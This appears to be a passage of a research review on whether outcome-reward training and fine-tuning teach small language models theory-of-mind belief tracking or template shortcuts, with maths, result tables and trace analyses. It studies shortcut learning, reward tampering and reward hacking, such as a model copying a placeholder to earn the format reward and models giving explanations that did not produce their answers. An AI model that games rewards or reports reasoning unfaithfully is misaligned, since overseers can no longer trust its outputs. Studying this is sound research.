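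The conflict items could expose the rule, but 91 per cent of their groups have no effect because all eight responses in each are wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a related problem in theorem proving, where GRPO mostly reinforced solutions that were already likely and did little to reinforce rare correct ones.

### When training favours tracking instead

Let a be the accuracy of the model's tracking and c the share of conflict items. Suppose one response in a group tracks beliefs and the other seven use the rule. The tracking response gets −√7 if it fails on an ordinary question and +√7 if it succeeds on a conflict item. In the other two cases, all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, and it gets nothing. Its average advantage is therefore

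√7 × [c·a − (1 − c)(1 − a)] = √7 × [a − (1 − c)]

The rule's accuracy is 1 − c, so training favours tracking if and only if tracking is more accurate than the rule. With the invented numbers, the average is √7 × (0.60 − 0.95), or about −0.93.

This condition is exact only while tracking is rare. If half of the responses track beliefs, success on a conflict item is common and its advantage is only about 1, while a failure on an ordinary question is still rare and still gets an advantage of about −2.65. With groups of eight, tracking must then be about 96 per cent accurate to break even, and with very large groups it must be more than 99 per cent accurate.

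Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, reach a similar condition for a simpler training method that learns only from responses with correct answers. They divide the probability of a correct answer when the model makes a particular choice by the probability when it doesn't. On average, training reinforces the choice if this ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if below 1. For tracking in the illustration, the ratio is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63.

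### Could the model just learn to track better?

The best objection to premise 3 is that GRPO reinforces individual responses, and successful tracking never gives a wrong answer. The table below separates successful tracking from failed tracking. It uses the batch-wide comparison from Sarangi and Salam's training method, so groups whose answers are all right or all wrong also count.

| Response | Share of responses | Accuracy | Average advantage |
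|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tracking | 1.2% | 100% | +0.25 |
| The rule | 98% | 95% | +0.03 |
| Failed tracking | 0.8% | 0% | −4.07 |

A successful tracking response gets about eight times as much reinforcement as a response that uses the rule. If training could increase successful tracking without also increasing failed tracking, the model would learn to track beliefs well. But the model cannot predict, when it starts to track, whether it will succeed. An update after a failure can make that particular mistake less likely, or it can make the model less likely to track beliefs at all.

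Which effect is larger will depend on the model, and the illustration leaves this out by holding accuracy at 60 per cent. Tracking could still replace the rule if its accuracy passed the rule's before the model had almost stopped using tracking. Premise 3 is therefore a tendency, strongest when the model's mistakes are varied and hard to correct one at a time.

### Is the rule really more accurate?

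On Hi-ToM, a shortcut probably gets more answers right than an untrained model's step-by-step reasoning. Before training, Sarangi and Salam's seven-billion-parameter model got 44 per cent of the questions right when asked to reason step by step, and only 29 per cent at third order. Zhong and colleagues report that their rule gets 95 per cent right overall and 99 per cent at third and fourth order, though its accuracy on stories with deceptive claims is doubtful.

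The model may have tracked beliefs in some responses and guessed in others, so these scores don't directly measure how accurately it tracks them. But for its third-order tracking to match the rule, it would have had to track beliefs in less than 30 per cent of its responses and get nearly all the others wrong, which is possible but not very likely.

Premise 2 also requires the model to use the rule at least occasionally before training, since training can't reinforce a response that never occurs. Research on simplicity bias, neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, gives a reason to expect this. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, number of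 white pixels or position, and it learned to use position.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute such choices partly to the standard training procedure, which favours simple functions, and partly to the usual measure of error, under which a network learns little more once it has found a simple predictor. What counts as simple also depends on the network. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used position in this task. Naming a container from the text seems simpler than tracking nested beliefs, but nobody has shown this for a language model already trained on many stories.

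The stars and moons also illustrate underspecification, which means that several rules fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one a model learns. In Hi-ToM's stories without claims, for example, the earliest-leaver rule is always right, so c is zero and even perfect tracking can only match it. If the model already uses the rule every time, all eight responses are right and training stops changing the model. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

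### Model size, conflict items and answer options

Larger models should be less vulnerable to the shortcut if they start out tracking beliefs more accurately. Before training, Zhong and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model answered 49.5 per cent of ExploreToM questions correctly, and their seven-billion-parameter model answered 62 per cent. Both scores are far below the 87 to 91 per cent that surface rules achieve on ExploreToM. A model that already tracked beliefs with 98 per cent accuracy might improve if trained on the same data.

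Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model's starting point can determine what it learns. In their example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice is always correct, while writing 2 twice is correct only if the prompt was 1. Writing one of each is always wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p each time. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, and if its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal when p is one third. With the same reward and data, a model that starts with p above one third learns the perfect solution, while one that starts below it ends up being right half of the time.

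The more conflict items there are, the less accurate tracking has to be to earn more reward than the shortcut. Tracking must be more than 95 per cent accurate when 5 per cent of the questions are conflict items, but only more than 80 per cent accurate when 20 per cent are. If a model's tracking is 60 per cent accurate, more than 40 per cent of the questions must be conflict items. On ExploreToM's container questions, the last-container rule fails 28 per cent of the time, so tracking would need to be more than 72 per cent accurate, assuming there is no better rule. Each rule has its own conflict items, so adding questions that defeat one rule may not make another less accurate.

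Questions with few answer options allow cruder rules. When a false-belief question has two containers, as in the children's tasks, a model can answer it correctly just by ruling out the object's real location. With 15 containers, that rule leaves 14 to choose from, and a random choice among them is right only about 7 per cent of the time.

Training also rewards more faulty reasoning when there are few options. Suppose again that 40 per cent of tracking attempts go wrong, but that the model then guesses at random among all the options. With two options, its tracking accuracy rises to 80 per cent, but a quarter of the rewarded tracking responses contain faulty reasoning. With 15 options, only about 4 per cent do.

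Barzilai and colleagues analyse an extreme case of this problem. A model has to learn which of d numbers, each 1 or −1, to multiply together, and every wrong selection still gives the right answer half of the time. Deciding correctly whether to include one number helps only if all the other decisions are correct too. With ten numbers and a model that starts by choosing at random, getting any one decision right makes success only 1/512 more likely, in relative terms, than getting it wrong. Belief stories should be easier, because a partly correct record of who saw what usually helps.

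### Why outcome rewards work in mathematics

The success of outcome rewards in mathematics looks like a counterexample. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with these rewards. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. For every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024, the trained model was more likely to succeed at least once.

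They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning, on the assumption that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They write these two probabilities as α and β. With large groups, the average advantage of correct reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where p is the share of responses with correct reasoning. The gap α − β is usually large in mathematics, because a wrong method rarely produces exactly the right number. In the illustration, α is 1 for successful tracking and β is about 0.94 for everything else, since the rule counts as incorrect reasoning but is nearly always right. The theorem still applies, but the gap is only about 0.06.

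Barzilai and colleagues add that outcome rewards work well when each wrong step tends to ruin the answer. If only one wrong step in five is harmless, choosing the correct step makes success at least five times as likely, and training time grows only with the square of the number of steps. But a model that skips belief tracking on a leave-only story and uses the earliest-leaver rule still answers correctly, so it loses no reward.

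So premise 2 usually fails in mathematics, which is why outcome rewards succeed there. But some problems that look mathematical also have shortcuts. Yu and colleagues found that their model wrote out useful calculations for geometry problems, but its accuracy on matrix manipulation could improve even as its reasoning shrank to vague plans.

### Supervised fine-tuning on answers

Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone has the same blind spot. It minimises

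−log p(correct answer | story, question)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Nothing in this expression depends on how the model arrived at that probability, so on ordinary questions the rule and belief tracking do equally well.

When all eight responses to a conflict item are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from it, whereas supervised fine-tuning always pushes the model towards the correct answer. If the model gives the rule's answer a probability of 99 per cent on every question, the error is 4.6 on a conflict item, where the correct answer gets the remaining 1 per cent, and 0.01 on an ordinary question. Conflict items then account for about 96 per cent of the total error, although they are only 5 per cent of the questions. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model strongly to get them right, but the model could do so by memorising them or by learning a second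 rule for the exceptions.

Zhong and colleagues found that both kinds of training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM, and concluded that the dataset was the root cause. This is the best objection to blaming the reward, and it is partly right, because the same reward would favour tracking on data where no rule was more accurate. But a reward that also checked the stated beliefs could distinguish the rule from tracking on the existing data. The problem therefore requires both a dataset that permits the shortcut and a reward that does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

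### Shortcuts and tampering with the reward

Sarangi and Salam describe their models as "hacking" the statistical patterns of the training data. This differs from reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the checking program or the stored answers. After tampering, a wrong answer can get full reward, but a model that uses a shortcut gets full reward only when its answer is correct, so it loses the reward on conflict items.

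A badly chosen reward is a separate problem. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. It didn't interfere with the scoring, but its reward for not losing was a poor measure of how well it played. In a belief story, by contrast, the correct answer to the question really is the container where Sally thinks the marble is.

Developers can guard against tampering by keeping the checking program out of the model's reach, and can fix the Tetris problem by rewarding something closer to good play. Neither remedy would help with a shortcut, because the checking program already works correctly and accepts only right answers.

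## What training on shortcut-prone data does to accuracy elsewhere

If training on belief stories teaches a model to track beliefs, its accuracy should also rise on belief stories from other datasets. Training that mainly strengthens a shortcut should raise accuracy on the training dataset, but accuracy should stay flat or fall wherever the shortcut stops working. All three training studies tested this, but they used different held-out datasets and reached different conclusions.

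### Seven mixtures of three datasets

Sarangi and Salam started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They took 900 training questions each from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM and trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. They trained each model for ten passes through the data and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

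They also tried to discourage shortcuts. They used two-option false-belief questions from FANToM, and added true-belief and factual questions. One in ten Hi-ToM questions was factual, and 70 per cent of the ExploreToM questions needed theory of mind. They kept OpenToM, FANToM's list questions and Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions out of training.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Bold marks the datasets each model trained on.

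| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM, two options | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | **82.9** | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | **91.5** | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | **85.1** | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM, FANToM | **71.7** | **93.0** | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | **81.2** | 24.0 | **83.2** | 61.2 | 45.9 |
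| FANToM, ExploreToM | 42.5 | **91.0** | **79.0** | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | **81.2** | **92.0** | **81.1** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the data it trained on, but not much on anything else. This was also true of the model trained on all three datasets, which scored over 80 per cent on each of them but 59.4 per cent on OpenToM, almost the same as before training. Accuracy on the held-out tests stayed flat throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

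Sarangi and Salam call this narrow overfitting. It looks more like shortcut learning under the distinction Geirhos and colleagues draw between the two, because the models also did well on new questions from the same datasets.

The OpenToM test had 600 questions, so chance alone could move a score by about four points either way. The results rule out a large improvement but not a small one. OpenToM also includes kinds of questions that the training data don't, such as whether a container is now fuller. Its second-order location questions are a fairer comparison, since Hi-ToM has the same kind. Training on Hi-ToM raised accuracy on Hi-ToM's second-order questions from 48.3 to 77.5 per cent, while accuracy on OpenToM's second-order location questions went from 44 to 42 per cent.

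The lack of improvement on FANToM's list questions is harder to excuse because they are about the same conversations as its two-option questions. Giving credit only for exactly correct lists should, if anything, magnify an improvement in the underlying judgements. If a list depended on four independent judgements, a score of 43 per cent would mean about 81 per cent of the judgements were right. Raising that to 90 per cent would raise the list score to 66 per cent.

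The untrained model scored 27 per cent on the two-option questions, which is oddly low given that guessing would get about 50. Unless many of its answers were unusable, it must have picked the wrong option fairly consistently. But it got 43 per cent of the lists exactly right, so it seems to have tracked who had heard what better than its two-option answers suggested. Training may mostly have taught it which sort of option to pick, which would explain how accuracy could rise by 64 points on the two-option questions and fall by two on the lists.

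### Accuracy that rises with the order of belief

Sarangi and Salam trained six more models on 900 Hi-ToM questions each, varying which orders of belief the questions covered. The last row gives the calculated score of a rule that ignores the names in the question and always answers with where the object was when the first character left. That row is not from their paper.

| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
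|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Second | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Third | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Fourth | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First and second | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| First to fourth | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |
| *First-exit rule, calculated* | *39%* | *61%* | *78%* | *90%* |

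The untrained model generally did worse at higher orders. The model trained on orders one to three did better at each successive order and scored 94.2 per cent at fourth order, which was not in its training data. Sarangi and Salam think it is very unlikely that the model suddenly mastered deeply nested beliefs. They infer that it found a pattern in the story template that is more reliable at higher orders.

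The rising scores are good evidence that the model wasn't working through the nested beliefs one name at a time, but they don't show that its method was unsound. The earliest-leaver rule is correct when characters only leave. The departure it uses is on average the third for a first-order question but usually the first for a fourth-order one, so a model that had learned this rule would need to follow less of the story at higher orders and might well make fewer mistakes.

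The model trained only on fourth-order questions provides better evidence, because its first-order accuracy fell by about 31 points, to 35.0 per cent. Learning to work out what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dan thinks should not make a model worse at working out what Dan thinks.

The first-exit rule would produce almost exactly this pattern. Suppose five characters leave one after another, and each has an even chance of moving the object before leaving. If the earliest leaver named in the question was the jth to go, the rule is right when none of the second to jth characters moved the object, which has probability (1/2)^(j−1). (This ignores the small chance that someone moves it back.) At first order, j is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, so the expected accuracy is

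(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) / 5 ≈ 0.39

At fourth order, j is 1 four times in five and 2 otherwise, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

The fourth-order model's scores are four to nine points below the calculated ones at every order. The calculated scores should be somewhat too high, because the calculation leaves out the deceptive claims in half the stories and also leaves out stories with several chapters. It is hard to see why belief tracking would produce four scores this close to the calculated ones, though the match doesn't prove that the model used this rule.

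It also explains why the mixture of orders mattered so much. About 61 per cent of first-order questions are conflict items for the first-exit rule, compared with 10 per cent of fourth-order questions. Every model trained on some first-order questions kept a first-order accuracy of at least 63 per cent, while models trained on none fell to 43 per cent or lower.

### The same success in much smaller models

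Lu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used Hi-ToM's script to generate 3,000 new questions, 600 at each order from zero to four, and kept all the fourth-order questions for testing. The training set combined 2,000 of the lower-order questions with 1,200 ExploreToM questions. They trained each model once by reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 2 points for the answer and 1 for the format, and once by supervised fine-tuning on the answers.

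Each cell below gives accuracy before training, then after reinforcement learning and after fine-tuning. The last model is a longer-context version of the seven-billion-parameter one, able to read much longer texts.

| Parameters | Fourth-order Hi-ToM | ToMi | ExploreToM in natural prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 → 85.8 / 88.2 | 29.4 → 54.3 / 77.8 | 55.0 → 72.6 / 69.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 → 89.3 / 86.2 | 54.1 → 75.9 / 76.3 | 43.5 → 70.7 / 74.7 |
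| 3 billion | 27.5 → 88.2 / 92.7 | 47.8 → 80.2 / 79.6 | 49.8 → 78.1 / 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 → 82.8 / 94.0 | 54.7 → 74.0 / 80.9 | 45.4 → 74.8 / 78.0 |
| 7 billion, long texts | 17.8 → 94.5 / 93.7 | 54.9 → 81.1 / 81.1 | 41.5 → 77.2 / 75.6 |

After training, even the smallest model scored far higher than GPT-4o's 46.2 per cent on fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues describe this as successful generalisation, but they doubt that these benchmarks require explicit reasoning about mental states, partly because the smaller models' written reasoning got shorter as their accuracy rose.

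Fourth-order accuracy is weak evidence of a general ability in these models. The first-exit rule would get about 90 per cent on stories without claims, roughly what most of the models scored. The models may also have seen the test stories in training. Hi-ToM's script writes one question of each order for every story, so the 600 questions at each order probably came from the same 600 stories. If so, the models had trained on lower-order questions about nearly all of the fourth-order test stories. They can't simply have memorised those stories, though, since they also scored between 71 and 87 per cent on the original Hi-ToM dataset.

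ToMi was the only dataset in the study not used for training. The trained models scored between 74 and 81 per cent on it, except for the smallest model after reinforcement learning. That is a clear improvement, but the audit's two rules for reality and memory questions reportedly score 75 per cent, so the models could have gained most of their points on those control questions. Settling this would require separate scores for false-belief questions.

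The ToMi improvement also needed very little training. Models that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on only 800 questions still scored between 77 and 81 per cent. The researchers note that such a quick improvement could come from a simple rule, or from an ability that the models already had but weren't using.

Reinforcement learning left accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, almost unchanged, while fine-tuning reduced it to nearly zero. The drop probably occurred because fine-tuning taught the models to answer immediately, which works badly for multi-step arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about belief tracking.

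### General ability or shared template?

Sarangi and Salam describe their best fourth-order score, 94.2 per cent, as exploitation of the template, while Lu and colleagues describe theirs, 94.5 per cent, as generalisation. The overlap between each test and its training data helps explain the disagreement.

He et al. built Hi-ToM by adapting scripts from Nematzadeh et al. and adding irrelevant sentences, as in ToMi. As a result, Hi-ToM and ToMi share sentence patterns, such as "Amelia moved the jeans to the treasure_chest" and "Lily moved the tangerine to the red_bottle". Sclar et al. call Hi-ToM the successor of ToMi and describe ExploreToM as a conceptual superset of earlier work. A model trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM has therefore seen nearly every kind of event that occurs in ToMi. OpenToM borrows the basic plot, in which an object is moved without someone's knowledge, but tells it in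 more varied prose.

The table arranges results for the seven-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning by what the test shared with the training data.

| Study | Training data | Test | Shared with training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | fourth-order Hi-ToM | script and wording | 28.8 → 82.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | ToMi | kinds of event, much of the wording | 54.7 → 74.0 |
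| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | ExploreToM in natural prose | kinds of plot and question | 45.4 → 74.8 |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM | FANToM lists | conversations | 43.0 → 40.9 |
| Sarangi and Salam | all three | OpenToM | basic plot | 59.2 → 59.4 |

Accuracy improved only on tests that closely resembled the training stories and questions. This would happen if the training data and those tests shared a shortcut. It would also happen if the models had learned to track beliefs, but only in stories with familiar sentences and questions with a familiar form.

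The natural-prose version of ExploreToM helps a little to separate these explanations, because it changes the wording of the stories but keeps their plots. After reinforcement learning, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 91.7 per cent on the plain versions and 74.8 per cent on the rewritten ones. Part of this drop may be due to the rewriting itself. Sclar and colleagues had a person answer samples of both kinds, and the answers matched the official ones on 99 per cent of the plain stories but only 89 per cent of the rewritten ones. New wording therefore seems to remove some of what these models had learned, but not most of it.

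The opposite change, using familiar sentences to tell an unfamiliar kind of story, would be more informative. Hi-ToM's sentences could describe someone who comes back alone or watches unnoticed through a window. A model that tracks beliefs should do nearly as well on these stories as on the usual ones, while a model that relies on departures should give predictable wrong answers. If accuracy stayed high on these stories but fell when a familiar plot appeared in new prose, the model would be having trouble reading the prose rather than tracking beliefs.

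ToMi already contains some of the necessary test items. In its second-order false-belief stories, Sally comes back and sees the object in its new container, so any rule that relies on her departure gets her own belief wrong. Lu and colleagues could check their models' answers about her own belief in these stories without writing new ones.

### Training on ExploreToM alone

Zhong and colleagues trained models with three and seven billion parameters on ExploreToM, then tested them on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, which they kept out of training. They used supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of reinforcement learning, one in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and one in which it gave only an answer and the reward depended only on whether that answer was correct. Each score is the average of three runs.

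| Training | 3 billion: ExploreToM | 3 billion: Hi-ToM | 7 billion: ExploreToM | 7 billion: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All six trained models scored above 93 per cent on ExploreToM but lost between six and ten points on Hi-ToM. Sarangi and Salam's ExploreToM model, trained with a different reinforcement-learning method, lost a similar amount, falling from 44.4 to 37.1 per cent. These drops are more informative than a high score would be, because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own and a model that had learned to track beliefs should have improved.

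Zhong and colleagues draw two further conclusions from the ExploreToM scores. They argue that shortcuts hide the advantage of larger models, because the two sizes scored almost the same. They also argue that shortcuts reverse the ranking of the training methods, because reinforcement learning with reasoning came last on ExploreToM and first on their cleaner datasets. Both effects could instead arise because every score is within seven points of the maximum, which leaves little room for a better model or method to stand out. The first conclusion is still plausible, since a simple rule shouldn't need a large model, but a spread of two or three points is weak evidence for the second.

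Training on ExploreToM seems to have made Sarangi and Salam's model somewhat worse at whatever it did before on Hi-ToM, perhaps by pulling some of its answers towards a later container. The trained model scored 59.2, 41.7, 25.0 and 22.5 per cent at orders one to four, which follows the untrained model's pattern at a lower level. These scores don't support the idea that the model simply applied ExploreToM's last-container rule to Hi-ToM. On the same assumptions as before, that rule would score about 39, 16, 10 and 8 per cent.

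Sclar and colleagues got the opposite result using the same source of stories. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 79,700 ExploreToM examples, and its accuracy rose from 30 to 59 per cent on Hi-ToM and from 68 to 95 per cent on ToMi. Simple rules for the reality and memory questions can't explain the ToMi score, because even if those questions made up half the dataset and the model got them all right, it would still have to answer 90 per cent of the belief questions correctly to reach 95 per cent overall.

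| Test of the Llama model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1, a score from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The largest improvements are again on the datasets most like ExploreToM. Sclar and colleagues suggest that FANToM didn't improve because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the training examples had at most 300. The gains on BigToM and OpenToM are harder to attribute to a shared template, but they are small enough to have other causes.

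So training on ExploreToM doesn't always harm performance on Hi-ToM. The studies started from different models, and Sclar and colleagues used a very large training set that combined plain and rewritten stories, with questions balanced for each story type. Any of these could account for the difference in results. The simplest test would be to fine-tune Qwen on their data.

### Does the fault lie with the reward or the data?

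Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop in Hi-ToM accuracy to the dataset because accuracy fell with every training method they used. They kept the data the same and changed the training method, so their experiment shows that replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning didn't prevent the drop. It doesn't rule out the reward as a cause, because all three methods scored the model on its final answer, apart from a possible bonus for format.

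Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama models on 85,000 examples each, varying only the share of stories with at least one question that required theory of mind. That share was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The models needed a large share of such stories to reach high accuracy on ToMi. This is better evidence that the data matter, because the training method stayed the same.

A drop in accuracy on another dataset isn't a reliable sign of a shortcut in the training data, either. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenToM, which their audit had not flagged, its accuracy on ToMATO fell from 67.5 to 56.8 per cent, a bigger loss than any in the ExploreToM experiment. Fine-tuning on one narrow type of question can evidently harm performance on another type even when nobody has found a shortcut.

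### One family of models, few runs and different formats

The three main training studies all used Qwen2.5 models with at most seven billion parameters. The contrary result came from the only other model family tested, so the Qwen results alone are a poor basis for generalising about language models. None of these experiments included the much larger models that most people use.

Most of the figures also come from single training runs. Zhong and colleagues averaged three, but Sarangi and Salam trained one model per mixture. In Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the long-text model scored 80.5 per cent on Hi-ToM after training on 800 questions, 68.0 per cent after 1,600 and 86.5 per cent after 3,200. The extra data is unlikely to explain both the fall and the rise, so the details of a run can probably shift a score by ten points or more. A drop of seven points in a single run is therefore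 weak evidence. The drop from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM is more credible because two research groups found it independently.

Differences in answer format are the hardest problem to rule out. ExploreToM's answers are short phrases, Hi-ToM has 15 options and OpenToM has its own set of labels. A model could get better at tracking beliefs and still score lower because training made it worse at choosing from a list. Zhong and colleagues accept that, because of these differences, their tests between datasets don't measure the transfer of theory of mind alone.

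Hi-ToM's zeroth-order questions are an easy control because they use the same stories and the same 15 options as the belief questions but ask only where the object really is. If training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy equally on both kinds of question, the likely cause would be the format or the length of the stories. The format could not be the cause if accuracy fell only on the belief questions.

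## Whether a model's written reasoning shows belief tracking

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the trained models track beliefs or follow a rule, which is a reason to look for the procedure in their reasoning traces. If a trace includes "Ben left before Carl moved the ball, so Ben still thinks it is in box 3", the model seems to have kept a record of what Ben believes.

That inference mixes up three questions. Is the trace coherent, meaning that its statements fit the story and each other? Does it contain information that helps solve the problem? And did it cause the answer, so that a different trace would have led to a different answer? If a student copies a result from a neighbour and then writes a proof of it, the proof can be coherent and informative even though it played no part in getting the result.

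Models can also produce reasons that don't explain their answers. In an example from de Haan and colleagues, Jake fills a box with children's toys and then labels it "Nike shoes". One model answered a question about Jake incorrectly and justified its answer. When the researchers asked for its reasoning, it wrote that Jake knows about the toys because he put them there. This second explanation is sound, but it can't be how the model reached its wrong answer.

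### Traces that shrink as accuracy rises

Lu and colleagues found that their smaller models wrote much shorter responses after reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88.4 per cent shorter, while its accuracy rose from 40.67 to 79.17 per cent. The three-billion-parameter model's responses also shrank, but the seven-billion-parameter models kept writing at length. Lu and colleagues call the pattern in the smaller models "reasoning collapse" and describe the larger models as tracking beliefs explicitly.

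In one of their examples, Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, and Benjamin leaves after her. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves. William puts it back in the red envelope and leaves. Benjamin then tells Ella privately that the tomato is in the bathtub. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, because Ella left before anyone moved the tomato, and Gracie and William don't know about the private conversation.

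| Parameters | Trace after training | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, long texts | goes through the moves and who had already left | red envelope |
| 3 billion | Ella last saw it in the envelope, so William thinks she still believes that | red envelope |
| 1.5 billion | one sentence, which leaves out William and Benjamin | blue bathtub |
| 0.5 billion | "reasoning process here" | red envelope |

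The smallest model had copied a placeholder from its instructions, which was enough for the format reward. Its answer doesn't help explain what it did, because the red envelope is the first container in the story, the tomato's real location, and where the tomato was when the first character left.

The three-billion-parameter model left Benjamin out and still answered correctly. Omissions like this may often be harmless on Hi-ToM. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 120 of its fourth-order questions. In 85 per cent of them, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question that leaves off one or more of the last characters.

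A model with a short trace may still be reasoning, because language models do a great deal of computation that they never write down. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote no reasoning and were about as accurate as the others, and the study of "lookbacks" found an internal mechanism for matching characters to states. A model that writes only a placeholder could be tracking beliefs competently or following a very crude rule. Reasoning collapse therefore removes a possible source of evidence about the small models, but it isn't evidence that they use a shortcut.

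A long reasoning trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on one theory-of-mind benchmark, most of DeepSeek R1's errors came in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. On ToMATO, response length separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly. Hard questions could cause both long responses and errors, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) tested a prompt that starts the model's response from a character's point of view, and found that longer reasoning was not reliably associated with larger gains in accuracy.

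Lu and colleagues' long-text model also contradicts itself at times. In a story set in a tent, it wrote that Abigail leaves before Kayla enters, then that Abigail does not leave the tent. It still correctly answered that Abigail expects Kayla to search in the tent. The tent is the only room in the story, so the audit's room rule would have given the same answer.

### What a rating model can judge

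To measure quality on a larger scale, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the traces for 600 fourth-order questions, scoring each trace from 0 to 10 for logical coherence and for agreement with the story's facts. The table gives the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Trace quality | Fourth-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.826 | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.528 | 30.5% |
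| 3 billion, before training | 0.423 | 27.5% |
| 3 billion, after training | 0.598 | 88.2% |
| 7 billion, long texts, before training | 0.515 | 17.8% |
| 7 billion, long texts, after training | 0.717 | 94.5% |

After training, the three-billion-parameter model wrote much worse reasoning traces than GPT-4o but answered correctly nearly twice as often. That would be hard to explain if its answers came from its written reasoning. This mismatch seems to be better evidence against relying on that model's traces than their length is.

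By this measure, though, the traces of both models improved by similar amounts. The smaller model's rating rose by 0.175 and the larger one's by 0.202, which doesn't support a sharp division by size.

Some of that improvement may be an artefact. GPT-4.1 received the correct answer before the trace, and it scored coherence without the story. Trained models reach the right container far more often, and GPT-4.1 probably scores a trace higher when its conclusion matches the answer it was given. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* avoids this problem by limiting its comparison to questions that the model answered correctly under both prompts. Lu and colleagues could do the same with traces from before and after training.

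Zhong and colleagues also used models to rate the traces, with three scales out of 10. Logical consistency measures whether the trace is coherent, faithfulness whether it reflects the story without inventing events, and efficiency whether it is concise. Each row below names the dataset used to train the trained model.

| Dataset | Consistency | Faithfulness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM, which the audit flagged | 4.5 → 1.0 | 3.2 → 9.8 | 8.0 → 8.2 |
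| OpenToM, not flagged | 4.2 → 8.3 | 2.2 → 9.4 | 8.0 → 6.5 |
| ToMATO, not flagged | 5.4 → 8.8 | 4.1 → 9.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 |

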